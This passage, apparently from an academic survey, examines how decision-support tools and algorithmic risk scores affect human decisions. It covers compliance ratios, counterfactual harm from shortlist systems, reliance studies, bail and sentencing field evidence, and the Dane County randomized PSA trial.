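All the observed scores lie inside their ranges, so the bounds were correct. But the ranges overlap almost completely. A cautious designer who assumed a κ of 1 would have ranked the two complementary versions last. Both have a guaranteed minimum below the unassisted score of 69.5%, so the designer would have chosen to give no advice rather than the advice that worked best.

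A real firm would know even less, because it would not see how rejected applicants would have done. It could not fill in the column of mistakes among those rejected or calculate the κ needed for any "hire" advice, so it could not justify recommending even type D. From the remaining columns, it could conclude only that advice against types A and E becomes safe at κ values of 1.33 and 1.78, respectively.

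#### Choosing the advice that worked best for each type

Once a designer has tested several kinds of advice on randomly chosen people, there is no need to guess whether people will follow it. For each type of applicant, McLaughlin and Spiess find the group of subjects that made the most accurate decisions and adopt the advice that group saw. They call this an intent-to-treat rule, after the analysis in medical trials that compares patients by the treatment they were offered, whether or not they took it. The rule likewise compares subjects by the advice they were shown, even if they didn't follow it.

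The resulting rule was "do not hire" for type A, no advice for types B and C, and "hire" for types D and E. This is the same as the triage advice, which one of the groups had already used, so we know its actual score was 78.8%, below the complementary advice's 81.6%.

This result is odd because the method is meant to combine the best parts of every group. The highest accuracies achieved on each type can't add up to less than any single group's overall score, so the method must have forecast at least 81.6% for the combined rule. The group that saw the combined rule's advice scored at least 2.8 points below that forecast. Part of the gap may be luck, since picking the best of several noisy results favours lucky groups. The gap is also a reason to doubt the method's assumption that people respond to a recommendation in the same way whatever else the tool recommends.

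### Shortlists that people must choose from

In the hiring game, the main unknown left by the control group's data was whether people would follow the advice. Other researchers have studied tools whose advice people cannot ignore. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested an image-labelling system that shows a shortlist of possible labels, called a prediction set, and requires the person to choose from it. A classifier scores every label, and the system lists the top label along with any others whose score passes a threshold. If the threshold is loose enough, the system lists every label and the person decides unassisted, while at the strictest threshold it lists only the top label, so the classifier determines the answer.

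The person can't ignore a shortlist, so the researchers don't have to estimate compliance. They also know the true label of every image, so no outcomes are missing. Because they face neither of the firm's problems, they can learn a good deal from unassisted decisions about what the tool would do.

#### Counterfactual harm

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines how often a decision support tool causes counterfactual harm, meaning that someone who would have been right alone is wrong when using the tool. Average accuracy can hide this harm, because a tool that corrects 100 errors and causes 60 has the same effect on accuracy as one that corrects 40 and causes none.

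In an earlier definition of harm, Richens and co-authors start from a decision made with the tool and ask what the person would have done without it. Measuring harm that way requires deploying the tool, which may cause the harm. Straitouri and colleagues start from the unassisted decision and ask what would have happened with the tool, so they can use baseline data.

Doing so requires an assumption about how people choose from shorter lists, and they consider two:

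- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: if a person would pick the true label from a longer list, that same person would also pick it from any shorter list that still contains it.
- *Interventional monotonicity*: for any given image, the probability that people pick the true label is at least as high with a shorter list as with a longer one, provided both contain it.

No experiment can check the stronger assumption, which is about each individual, because nobody can make the same decision about the same image both with and without the tool. Researchers can test the weaker assumption by giving different people different lists, because it concerns only averages.

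To see what each implies, suppose people have labelled 1,000 images without help and got 760 right. A designer then runs a shortlist system over the same images:

| | True label on the shortlist | True label missing |
|---|---|---|
| Right without help | 740 | 20 |
| Wrong without help | 210 | 30 |

Harm can only happen in the top row. In the 20 cases where the list omits the true label, the person is forced into an error. In the other 740 the true label is still available, and counterfactual monotonicity guarantees that a person who found it among all the labels would find it on the shorter list. The tool therefore harms exactly 20 people in 1,000, or 2%. In general,

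Counterfactual harm = share of cases where the person was right alone and the shortlist omits the true label

Under the weaker assumption, the 20 forced errors are only a minimum. Among the 950 images whose true label is on the list, people made 210 errors without help, so they will make at most 210 with the list. But these need not be the same 210 errors. The list might help all 210 people who were wrong and confuse 210 others who were right. Harm could then be as high as 20 + 210 = 230 in 1,000, so the range is 2% to 23%:

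Lowest harm = share right alone with the true label missing

Highest harm = lowest harm + share wrong alone with the true label listed

Under either assumption, the forecast is that between 740 and 950 of the 1,000 assisted decisions will be right. The stronger assumption matters only for knowing how many individuals would be worse off.

The upper bound can be very loose. If the list contains every label, the tool changes nothing and so causes no harm, but the upper bound on harm still equals the unassisted error rate, 24% in this example. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bounds is often large.

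#### Keeping harm below a limit

Straitouri and colleagues use the exact formula to choose how long the lists should be. The designer sets a limit, α, on the average rate of harm, takes n records of unassisted decisions, and counts how many people who were right would have lost the true label at each threshold. The method picks the threshold with the shortest lists for which

(number harmed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

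With 999 records and a harm limit of 2%, at most 19 of the recorded people may be harmed. The limit allows 20 harmed people in 1,000 cases, and the calculation counts the next, unseen case as one of the 20. If counterfactual monotonicity holds and new cases resemble the old ones, average harm will stay within the limit.

If only the weaker assumption holds, the designer has to keep both parts of the upper bound within the limit. In the example, the second part alone is 21%, so this shortlist would fail any limit below 21%, even if it harmed very few people.

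#### What people did with the shortlists

The researchers used photographs in 16 categories, such as dogs, clocks and trucks, distorted with noise to make them harder to recognise. In one data set, 145 people had made 32,431 unassisted guesses. For another, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, covering every shortlist their system could produce for 1,200 images. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, while the classifier was right 84.8% of the time.

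The data support interventional monotonicity. When the true label was on the list, people were more likely to pick it from a shorter list, except on easy images, where nearly everyone was right anyway. The researchers had too few answers to check each image separately, so they grouped images by difficulty. The assumption could therefore hold on average for a group but still fail for some images in it.

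Shorter lists make the choice easier but omit the true label more often, so raising accuracy can also increase harm. On the harder images, the lists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm. On easier images, where people alone were right 86% to 90% of the time, there was little trade-off. Every system that shortened the lists caused some harm. These harm figures come from the exact formula, so they depend on counterfactual monotonicity. The researchers observed people using the lists only for the harder images. For the easier ones, they estimated accuracy from unassisted guesses, using a model they had developed earlier.

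The harder images therefore provide a direct test of a forecast made from unassisted choices. The model uses the errors people make alone to predict what they would choose from a shortlist. For example, suppose people call a certain kind of blurred cat "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "bear" 10%. If the list contains only "cat" and "bear", the model predicts that they would pick "cat" 60/70, or 86%, of the time. Its predicted accuracy differed somewhat from people's actual accuracy, but followed the same trend as the lists changed.

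The forecast was less useful for choosing the best list length. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that lengths picked by algorithms that learned from people using the lists gave significantly higher accuracy than the length the model picked. Those algorithms learn quickly because they also use counterfactual monotonicity. If someone finds the true label on a long list, the algorithm counts that as a success for every shorter list that contains it. When the researchers scrambled the answers to violate the assumption for every image, one of these algorithms still found a setting whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best available.

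#### Letting people leave the shortlist

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also tested a lenient version with an "Other" option, which let people choose a label outside the list. Accuracy therefore depended again on whether people followed the list. It was lower than with the strict version at every competitive setting. The option would have raised accuracy if people had used it mainly when the list was wrong, but they picked the true label from outside a faulty list less often than they chose a wrong label when the true label was on the list.

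In the hiring game, overriding complementary advice raised accuracy by nearly ten points. Private information probably explains the difference from the image-labelling task. Subjects in the hiring game knew for certain that every engineer was good, while people labelling images saw the same picture as the classifier and had no comparable information for spotting its errors. A manager who has interviewed an applicant is more like the hiring subjects, unless the interview gave her little useful information.

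A hiring firm cannot solve this problem by forcing managers to choose from a shortlist. A yes-or-no hiring decision has only two options, so the shortlist would contain either one, in which case the tool would make the decision instead of the manager, or both, in which case it would give no advice.

### Whether people follow advice where they would have been wrong

Most experiments on advice report whether people with an algorithm do better than people alone or the algorithm alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, and that the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. A firm choosing a value for κ needs to know whether people followed too little advice, too much, or the wrong advice, and such an average does not show this.

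In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate two sources of loss when people use AI advice. For cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's, they compare the person's final score with the scores of two ideal decision-makers. The first makes the best possible use of the available information about when to accept the AI's answer. The second accepts it as often as the real person did, but in the best-chosen cases. The gap between the two ideal scores is the loss from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely. The gap between the second ideal score and the person's score is the loss from accepting it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

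The hiring manager from the second batch, who had a κ of 3, dropped 144 people who would have failed and 72 who would have succeeded, for a gain of 72. Someone who knew exactly which of those hires would fail would have dropped all 240 failures, for a gain of 240. That person would have gained 216 if limited to dropping 216 people, as the manager did. The manager fell short of the maximum by 168, of which only 24 comes from how often she followed the advice and 144 from her choice of cases. A κ well above 1 is therefore still far from perfect judgement.

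Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and co-authors in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did accept the AI's answers too often, but nearly all the loss in performance came from misjudging which answers to accept. Explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from these misjudgments.

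The size of that loss depends on how much an ideal decision-maker could have known. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the data as if they covered every possible case. When every question is different, this assumption lets the ideal decision-maker come close to knowing every answer, which makes people look worse than they should. The conclusions also held under a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together.

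Results varied by setting in the other reanalyses. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from human judgement. In another, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's came closer to relying on the AI the right amount overall, but were slightly worse at telling which advice to accept. Asking people for a first answer, which is necessary to measure κ directly, may therefore change the result.

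Professionals also have trouble combining algorithmic predictions with their own judgment. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions in some cases and background information about the patient in others. The background information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although the same features of an image will often mislead both a radiologist and an AI.

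Giving all advice too little weight would by itself reduce the benefit but not eliminate it. If the predictions changed the radiologists' assessments at all and performance still did not improve on average, some of the changes must have made the assessments worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, each case should go to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The August 2026 version of the paper reports the same two errors.

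The experiments since the 2024 meta-analysis have had mixed results. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment did much better than the single recommendation they saw, while the participants in the pension experiment did not detectably pick out the better parts of their advice.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studies how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. It finds the same neglect of AI advice as the radiology study, whose data it also reanalyses. In both experiments, people kept giving weight to their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. A firm can therefore reasonably expect low compliance, but it would still need to know whether the few recommendations its managers accept are the ones that correct their mistakes.

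## Records from courts, child protection and hiring after tools were introduced

Laboratory subjects lose little by ignoring good advice or following bad advice. Judges, child-protection workers and hiring managers answer for their decisions, so they may follow different advice than laboratory subjects would. Researchers have studied several places where such people already use a tool. Most of the tools are simple risk scores, often checklists whose points could be added up by hand, so the findings concern how people respond to such scores and do not measure the effects of current AI systems.

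### Agreement and compliance

Once a tool is in use, nobody sees what the person would have decided without it. Suppose the firm gives its manager "do not hire" advice on 1,000 new applicants like those in the second batch. As in the earlier example, she complies for 60% of the applicants she would otherwise have hired by mistake and 20% of those she would have been right to hire, so her compliance ratio (κ) is 3.

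| | Without advice | With "do not hire" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Hired and succeeded | 360 | 288 |
| Hired and failed | 240 | 96 |
| Rejected | 400 | 616 |

If the firm has only the right-hand column, it can calculate that she agreed with 62% of the recommendations and overrode 38%. It can't tell that she would have made 400 of the 616 rejections anyway, so it can't calculate her compliance rate, which is 216 out of 600, or 36%. A stricter manager who ignored the tool and hired the same 384 people would leave identical records.

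The firm can use the left-hand column to solve the problem for this kind of advice, provided it knows what the tool would have recommended in the earlier cases. If the two groups of applicants are comparable, advice only moves decisions towards the recommendation, and A equals D0, then the advice removed 144 of the 240 failures and 72 of the 360 successes, so the two compliance rates are 60% and 20%.

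For "hire" advice, we can estimate the gain from the same comparison, but not κ, which also depends on how many of the people the manager used to reject would have succeeded. Suppose she hires 128 more people per 1,000 when she has the advice, of whom 72 succeed and 56 fail, so she makes 16 more correct decisions. If 120 of the 400 people she used to reject would have succeeded, she complied on 60% of her mistakes and 20% of her correct rejections, and κ is 3. If 200 would have succeeded, the rates are 36% and 28%, and κ is about 1.3.

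### How much a recommendation changes decisions

In 2002, courts across Virginia began using a risk score when sentencing people for drug, larceny and fraud offences. The score adds up points for characteristics such as age, employment and criminal record. For defendants with low scores, it recommends diversion, which means probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response but often departed from the recommendations.

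The 2019 version of the paper shows how much agreement and compliance can differ. Judges diverted 44% of the defendants whom the tool recommended for diversion, but also 16% of those it did not, so some of the 44% would probably have been diverted anyway. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cutoff score with otherwise very similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 6 points don't count people who still went to jail but for less time, and defendants far from the cutoff may have fared differently. Still, an analyst who took 44% for the compliance rate would probably have greatly overestimated the tool's influence.

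Bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city show a similar gap. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined a tool that recommends detention for defendants at the highest of six levels of risk of a new arrest. Judges detained 46% of these defendants. But the release rate fell by only about 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation switches from release to detention. If advice only moves decisions towards the recommendation, about 14% of defendants near the threshold had judges who would have followed the tool whichever decision it recommended. This estimate may be too high, because the risk level on the judge's report also rises from 5 to 6 at the threshold.

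A policy change in Kentucky makes it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Before June 2011, judges could see each defendant's risk level but received no recommendation. The new policy recommended against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in these cases, relative to high-risk ones. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had been using in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff for the recommendation.

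Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. A judge could hardly have learned anything new about them from the risk level. Albright's explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they followed a recommendation.

Judges who follow advice to avoid blame have no particular reason to follow it more often in cases they would have got wrong. If avoiding blame is their main motive, κ is probably near 1. But κ can't be calculated from the size of the change in bail decisions alone, because the calculation also requires knowing which of the original decisions were mistakes. Lenient bail advice has the same problem as "hire" advice, since nobody knows how many detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

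Electoral pressure can also make judges follow harsh advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual behaviour. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that the extra compliance corrected the judges' mistakes.

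### Results before and after a tool arrives

A before-and-after comparison can estimate how much a tool changes average outcomes, which is what the hiring firm wants to know. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac measured how outcomes changed for eligible defendants after the state introduced the risk score, then subtracted the change for ineligible defendants. Their main outcome was a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. Court records contain this for every defendant, whatever the sentence, so the researchers did not have to estimate missing outcomes. They had to assume that outcomes in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the score.

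In the online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that incarceration rose by 1.0 percentage point and reoffending by 0.8 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 0.5. Neither change is clearly different from zero, so the tool produced no detectable improvement in either, although it did influence individual sentences.

The tool kept some people out of jail but left the overall jailing rate unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) attributed this to judges becoming harsher towards defendants without a diversion recommendation, which would mean that, in the hiring notation, A was not equal to D0. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper end of the recommended sentence, yet sentences for rape became about 24% shorter after courts adopted it. The researchers suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score.

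This is a problem for any firm that plans to give advice in some cases and assumes decisions in the rest will stay the same. It also affects κ when calculated from earlier and later records, because the calculation would count such changes as compliance.

Judges do not seem to have been correcting the tool's errors when they departed from its recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from more detailed data and found no evidence that it predicted which recommendations judges would ignore. The defendant's age did predict this, as judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert people under 23 than older people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, so this may reflect a different aim rather than a misjudgement of risk.

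The Virginia results therefore don't support a κ above 1. If reoffending is the only outcome that matters, leniency towards the young could push κ below 1. But the study can't measure κ, because its data contain no risk scores for defendants sentenced before the tool arrived, and nobody knows how those sent to jail would have behaved on probation.

Following the tool strictly would have had very different results from letting judges use it as they saw fit. In one of the appendix's simulations, courts give no jail or prison time to anyone the tool rates as low-risk, and the incarceration rate among eligible defendants falls by about 19 percentage points. Strict adherence would also have meant longer sentences for young people, according to the 2024 paper. A forecast that assumed judges would follow every recommendation would have predicted a large fall in incarceration that did not happen.

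A hiring test had better results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs in which the median worker stayed 99 days. An online questionnaire rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. The 2017 revision of the paper covers nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them made after testing began. The firms' locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

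The comparison uses only the people each location hired, so it does not require outcomes for rejected applicants. It assumes that nothing else improved at the same locations when they adopted the test. The firms chose to buy the test, so other firms might benefit less.

The gain suggests that κ was above its break-even value, provided that managers' other decisions did not also improve. The break-even value can be well below 1 if the test disagrees with managers mainly when they are wrong, so κ could have been above or below 1. The study can't narrow this down because it has no scores for applicants from before testing began, and because a manager with a fixed number of vacancies who turns down one applicant has to hire another, which mixes the effects of the two kinds of advice.

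### What overrides reveal

A manager who overrules a test may know something about the applicant that the test missed, or she may be making a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one goes unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers could see hourly output for about a quarter of hires, and in that group they found no evidence that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive workers.

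The managers who overrode most often therefore don't seem to have been the best informed. But the data contain hires, not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The comparison between managers also doesn't show how the rejected green applicants would have done. It is evidence against a high κ among managers who make many exceptions, but it doesn't measure κ.

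Angelova and colleagues went further by estimating how the algorithm would have done without the bail judges. They analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges went against 18% of recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share expected if the algorithm had released the same number of people. Keeping the number released the same prevents a judge's general leniency from being mistaken for skill or a lack of it.

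The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and their outcomes are missing. Since judges' shifts largely determined who heard which case, the researchers used differences in leniency between judges to estimate the missing outcomes. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below different risk-score cutoffs.

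Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released people at the judges' own rates. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 points) and 69% did worse than releasing people at random (standard error 14 points). The 2025 journal version by Angelova and colleagues also reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

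The comparison with random release depends on the straight line. Among defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, while the estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0. The main comparison depends on the line less. The researchers also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge for each group and assumed that all the remaining defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, which is the worst case for the algorithm. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. But worst-case bounds that didn't use the random assignment put the share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

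The study compares judges who had the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show that the recommendations made most judges worse or that κ was below 1. In the first batch of hires, the tool advised against 100, of whom 60 were bad and 40 good. If the manager follows the advice for 18 of the bad hires and 6 of the good ones, her κ is 30% divided by 15%, or 2, and the advice raises her total by 12. She still does worse than the algorithm, because following every recommendation would have raised her total by 20, and 42 of the 76 hires she makes against its advice are bad.

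Angelova and colleagues also report evidence that bears more directly on selective compliance. They trained a model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts the algorithm used. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of their own behaviour, which suggests that whatever else they were responding to was mostly noise. The more skilled judges outperformed the model, so they must have had useful private information. If the judges' choices about which recommendations to follow showed the same pattern, κ would be near or below 1 for most judges and above 1 for a minority. The researchers can't test this because they have no decisions that these judges made without the tool.

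The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. In a survey about when to set money bail, the skilled judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the less skilled judges became more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants. Former police officers were less likely to be among the skilled judges, but years of experience made no detectable difference.

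The differences between judges also persisted. If a judge's misconduct rate in earlier cases was predicted to be 1 point worse than the algorithm's, it was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in later cases. A single κ for a whole court or firm could therefore be wrong for nearly everyone in it. A firm could learn more by finding out which managers make good use of what they know.

### Erroneous scores in child protection

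Workers who answer the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether a report needs investigating. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

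Of these field studies, this one gives the most reason to think κ could be above 1. The workers had information from the call, which may have made a faulty score look implausible. Recalculating the scores also let the researchers identify errors without knowing what would have happened to every child.

Even so, part of the difference could be coincidence. Suppose a worker ignores the tool and makes the right decision 70% of the time, whether or not the score is faulty. She will agree with 70% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones, so she will look highly selective even though her compliance rate is zero. To measure κ, the researchers would need to know what workers would have decided about the same calls without a score.

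They would also need a different definition of error, because a miscalculated score can still lead to the right recommendation, and a correctly calculated one can lead to the wrong recommendation, since it is only a prediction. The study shows that workers did not defer blindly to the tool, but it does not show how often they followed its advice when their own decision would have been wrong, or when it would have been right.

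## Trials that randomise whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation

An organisation that has not yet adopted a tool can run a trial that randomises, for each new case, whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. The software computes a recommendation for every case but hides it in half of them, which form the control arm. The decisions in the control arm show what would have happened in the other arm without advice.

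Suppose the firm runs such a trial on "do not hire" advice, and each arm has 1,000 applicants like those in the second batch. If the manager responds as she did in the earlier example, her total is 120 in the control arm and 192 with advice, so the advice raised her total by 72, apart from sampling error. The firm can calculate this without a value of κ. It also doesn't have to assume monotonicity or that A equals D0, because the second total already includes everything she did differently when she had the tool.

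The same design works for the doctor whose untreated patients might have recovered anyway. The difference in recoveries between the arms is the effect of the advice. In general, such a trial point-identifies E[Y(D)] − E[Y(D0)] because it compares the outcomes of decisions that people actually made.

Average outcomes are not always enough to judge decisions, though. A court that looked only at missed court dates could keep them very low by detaining everyone. But it presumably also wants to avoid demanding bail from people who would have come back without it, and no record shows who those people are.

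### Why the change in errors is known when the errors are not

In the version of their paper published in PNAS in September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that a trial can settle this question too. They count two kinds of error a judge can make: releasing someone who then misses court, which the court always sees, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have appeared if released, which it never sees.

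Suppose a court runs a trial with 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 150 | 135 |
| Released and appeared | 600 | 605 |
| Required to pay cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let n be the number of people in an arm who would appear if the court released everyone. Nobody knows n, but because a lottery assigned the cases, it should be the same in both arms apart from chance. Without advice, the judge released 600 of these n people, so she required unnecessary bail from the other n − 600. With advice, she required it from n − 605. The totals are:

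Errors without advice = 150 + (n − 600) = n − 450

Errors with advice = 135 + (n − 605) = n − 470

The advice therefore prevented 20 errors per 1,000 cases, whatever n is. The error rates remain very uncertain. The number of people who would have appeared, n, is at least 605, because that many did in the second arm, and at most 850, because 150 in the first arm did not. The error rate is therefore between 15.5% and 40% without advice, and between 13.5% and 38% with it. These ranges overlap, but n is the same in both arms, so the difference is always 2 percentage points.

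In general,

Change in error rate = change in the share released who miss court − change in the share released who appear

A court may consider unnecessary bail more or less serious than a missed court date. If unnecessary bail counts ℓ times as much, we multiply the second term by ℓ. In the example, the weighted errors change by −15 − 5ℓ, so the advice reduces them for any positive ℓ.

The hiring score has the same form, so the gain of 72 in the manager's total means a net 72 fewer errors, with 144 fewer bad hires and 72 more good applicants turned away.

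A trial solves the identification problem, but its estimates can still be imprecise. With 1,000 cases per arm, the standard error of the difference in this example is about 3.3 points, so a fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance. The court would need roughly 10,000 cases per arm for a 95% confidence interval around a 2-point fall to exclude zero.

### The three conditions

The proof requires three things of the trial:

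- *Unconfounded assignment*: among cases with the same recorded features, whether the judge sees the advice is unrelated to the recommendation, to the decisions she might make and to what the arrestee would do.
- *Overlap*: every kind of case has some chance of being in either arm.
- *Single-blinding*: the advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision.

A lottery guarantees the first two assumptions. Without one, researchers have to assume that both hold and estimate each case's chance of receiving advice. None of the three assumptions restricts how the judge decides, so she can use as much private information as she likes. The notation also assumes that advice in one case does not affect her decisions in others, an assumption that *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines through simulation.

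Single-blinding is the same assumption as McLaughlin and Spiess's exclusion. The name comes from medical trials in which patients don't know which treatment they are getting. Here, the arrestee should not know whether the judge saw a recommendation. Suppose judges told some people that software had rated them high risk, and the warning made 10 more people per 1,000 willing to appear if released. The n in the second arm would then be 10 higher than in the first. The formula would still give 20 fewer errors, although the true reduction would be 10.

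### The Dane County trial

The Wisconsin figures on agreement between judges and a bail tool come from a trial of this kind. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a points checklist that uses age and nine facts about a person's charges and criminal history. For example, a pending charge adds 1 point towards the score for failing to appear and 3 towards the score for new criminal activity. Both scores run from 1 to 6, and a separate flag marks a raised risk of new violent crime. A second formula combines the two scores and the flag with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

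Between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the judge saw the assessment in about half of eligible cases. As *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains, a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, which made the assignment effectively random. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse 1,891 first arrests:

| | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
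|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool both for a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge for a signature bond, tool for cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge for cash bail, tool for a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Judge and tool both for cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The share of people required to pay cash bail was nearly the same without the assessment (25.2%) as with it (25.6%). Judges became harsher when the tool recommended cash bail and more lenient when it didn't, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. If the researchers had looked only at the overall rate, they might have concluded that judges ignored the tool.

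Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gives the estimated effects on errors when the outcome is new criminal activity. The intervals here are 95% intervals calculated from Shin's standard errors:

| Error | Change with the assessment (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Release followed by new criminal activity | +1.8 | −1.8 to +5.4 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +2.4 | −1.9 to +6.7 |
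| Either error | +4.2 | −2.8 to +11.2 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues present the estimates for failure to appear and new violent crime in a chart, and the intervals around these estimates also include zero. So the trial provides no evidence that the assessment improved judges' decisions on any of the three outcomes.

The PNAS article calls the error rate "unchanged" and the estimates relatively precise. Both descriptions are too strong, because the interval runs from a modest improvement to 11 more errors per 100 cases, which rules out a large benefit but not a substantial harm.

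#### Whether single-blinding held

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the prosecuting and defence attorneys saw the assessment whenever the judge did. A defence attorney could have told a client about the scores, or argued differently because of them. The method still works if a different argument affects only the judge's decision, but a conversation that changes how the client behaves after release would violate single-blinding.

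Conditions of release are a more serious concern. The tool also recommended a level of supervision, but the analysis of errors treats all signature bonds alike, without accounting for monitoring, drug testing or stay-away orders. If the assessment led judges to attach more supervision to some signature bonds, the same person might behave differently after release depending on the trial arm. Changes in the amount of cash bail matter less, because the formula does not use the outcomes of people who were required to pay it.

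#### The final results

The estimates of errors come from interim data. According to Shin, the data cover half of the study's observations and half of the follow-up period for each, and are suitable only for illustrating the method. The PNAS article used these data in 2025 with the same warning, and says they cover around 40% of the enrolled cases.

Griffin and colleagues submitted the trial's final report in January 2024. They found that decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations, but outcomes did not change significantly. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the assessment and 27% without it. There was also no significant change in failure to appear, new violent crime, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

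The shifts were larger for some arrestees than for arrestees overall. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, the assessment reduced the share who received a signature bond from 58% to 45%. Most of them instead had to pay bail of $500 or less.

The final results therefore replace the interim ones on average outcomes, and they also show no detectable effect of the assessment. But the summary of the final report does not give the change in error rates, so the interim estimate is still needed there. Analysing all the enrolled cases would probably reduce its standard error from 3.6 points to about 2.3, which would still leave a wide interval.

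The county decided to end randomisation without waiting for either set of results. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would start producing the assessment for eligible defendants in custody on January 3, 2020.

#### Choosing which cases get advice

The formula for the change in errors also applies within any group of cases, so a trial can help identify which cases to show the advice in. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for showing the assessment, considering only rules under which a higher score never made showing it less likely. For new criminal activity, the best rule was to show the assessment only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. This lowered the estimated error rate by 1.0 percentage point compared with never showing the assessment.

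The reverse rule, under which higher scores could only make showing the assessment less likely, did nearly as well, with a reduction of 0.9 points. For failure to appear, the reverse rule was far better, at 3.2 points against 0.1. The recommendation to reserve the assessment for extreme cases therefore depends on which outcome the court cares about. The true gains may also be smaller, because the search picked each rule for doing well in these data.

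### What the control arm could have shown by itself

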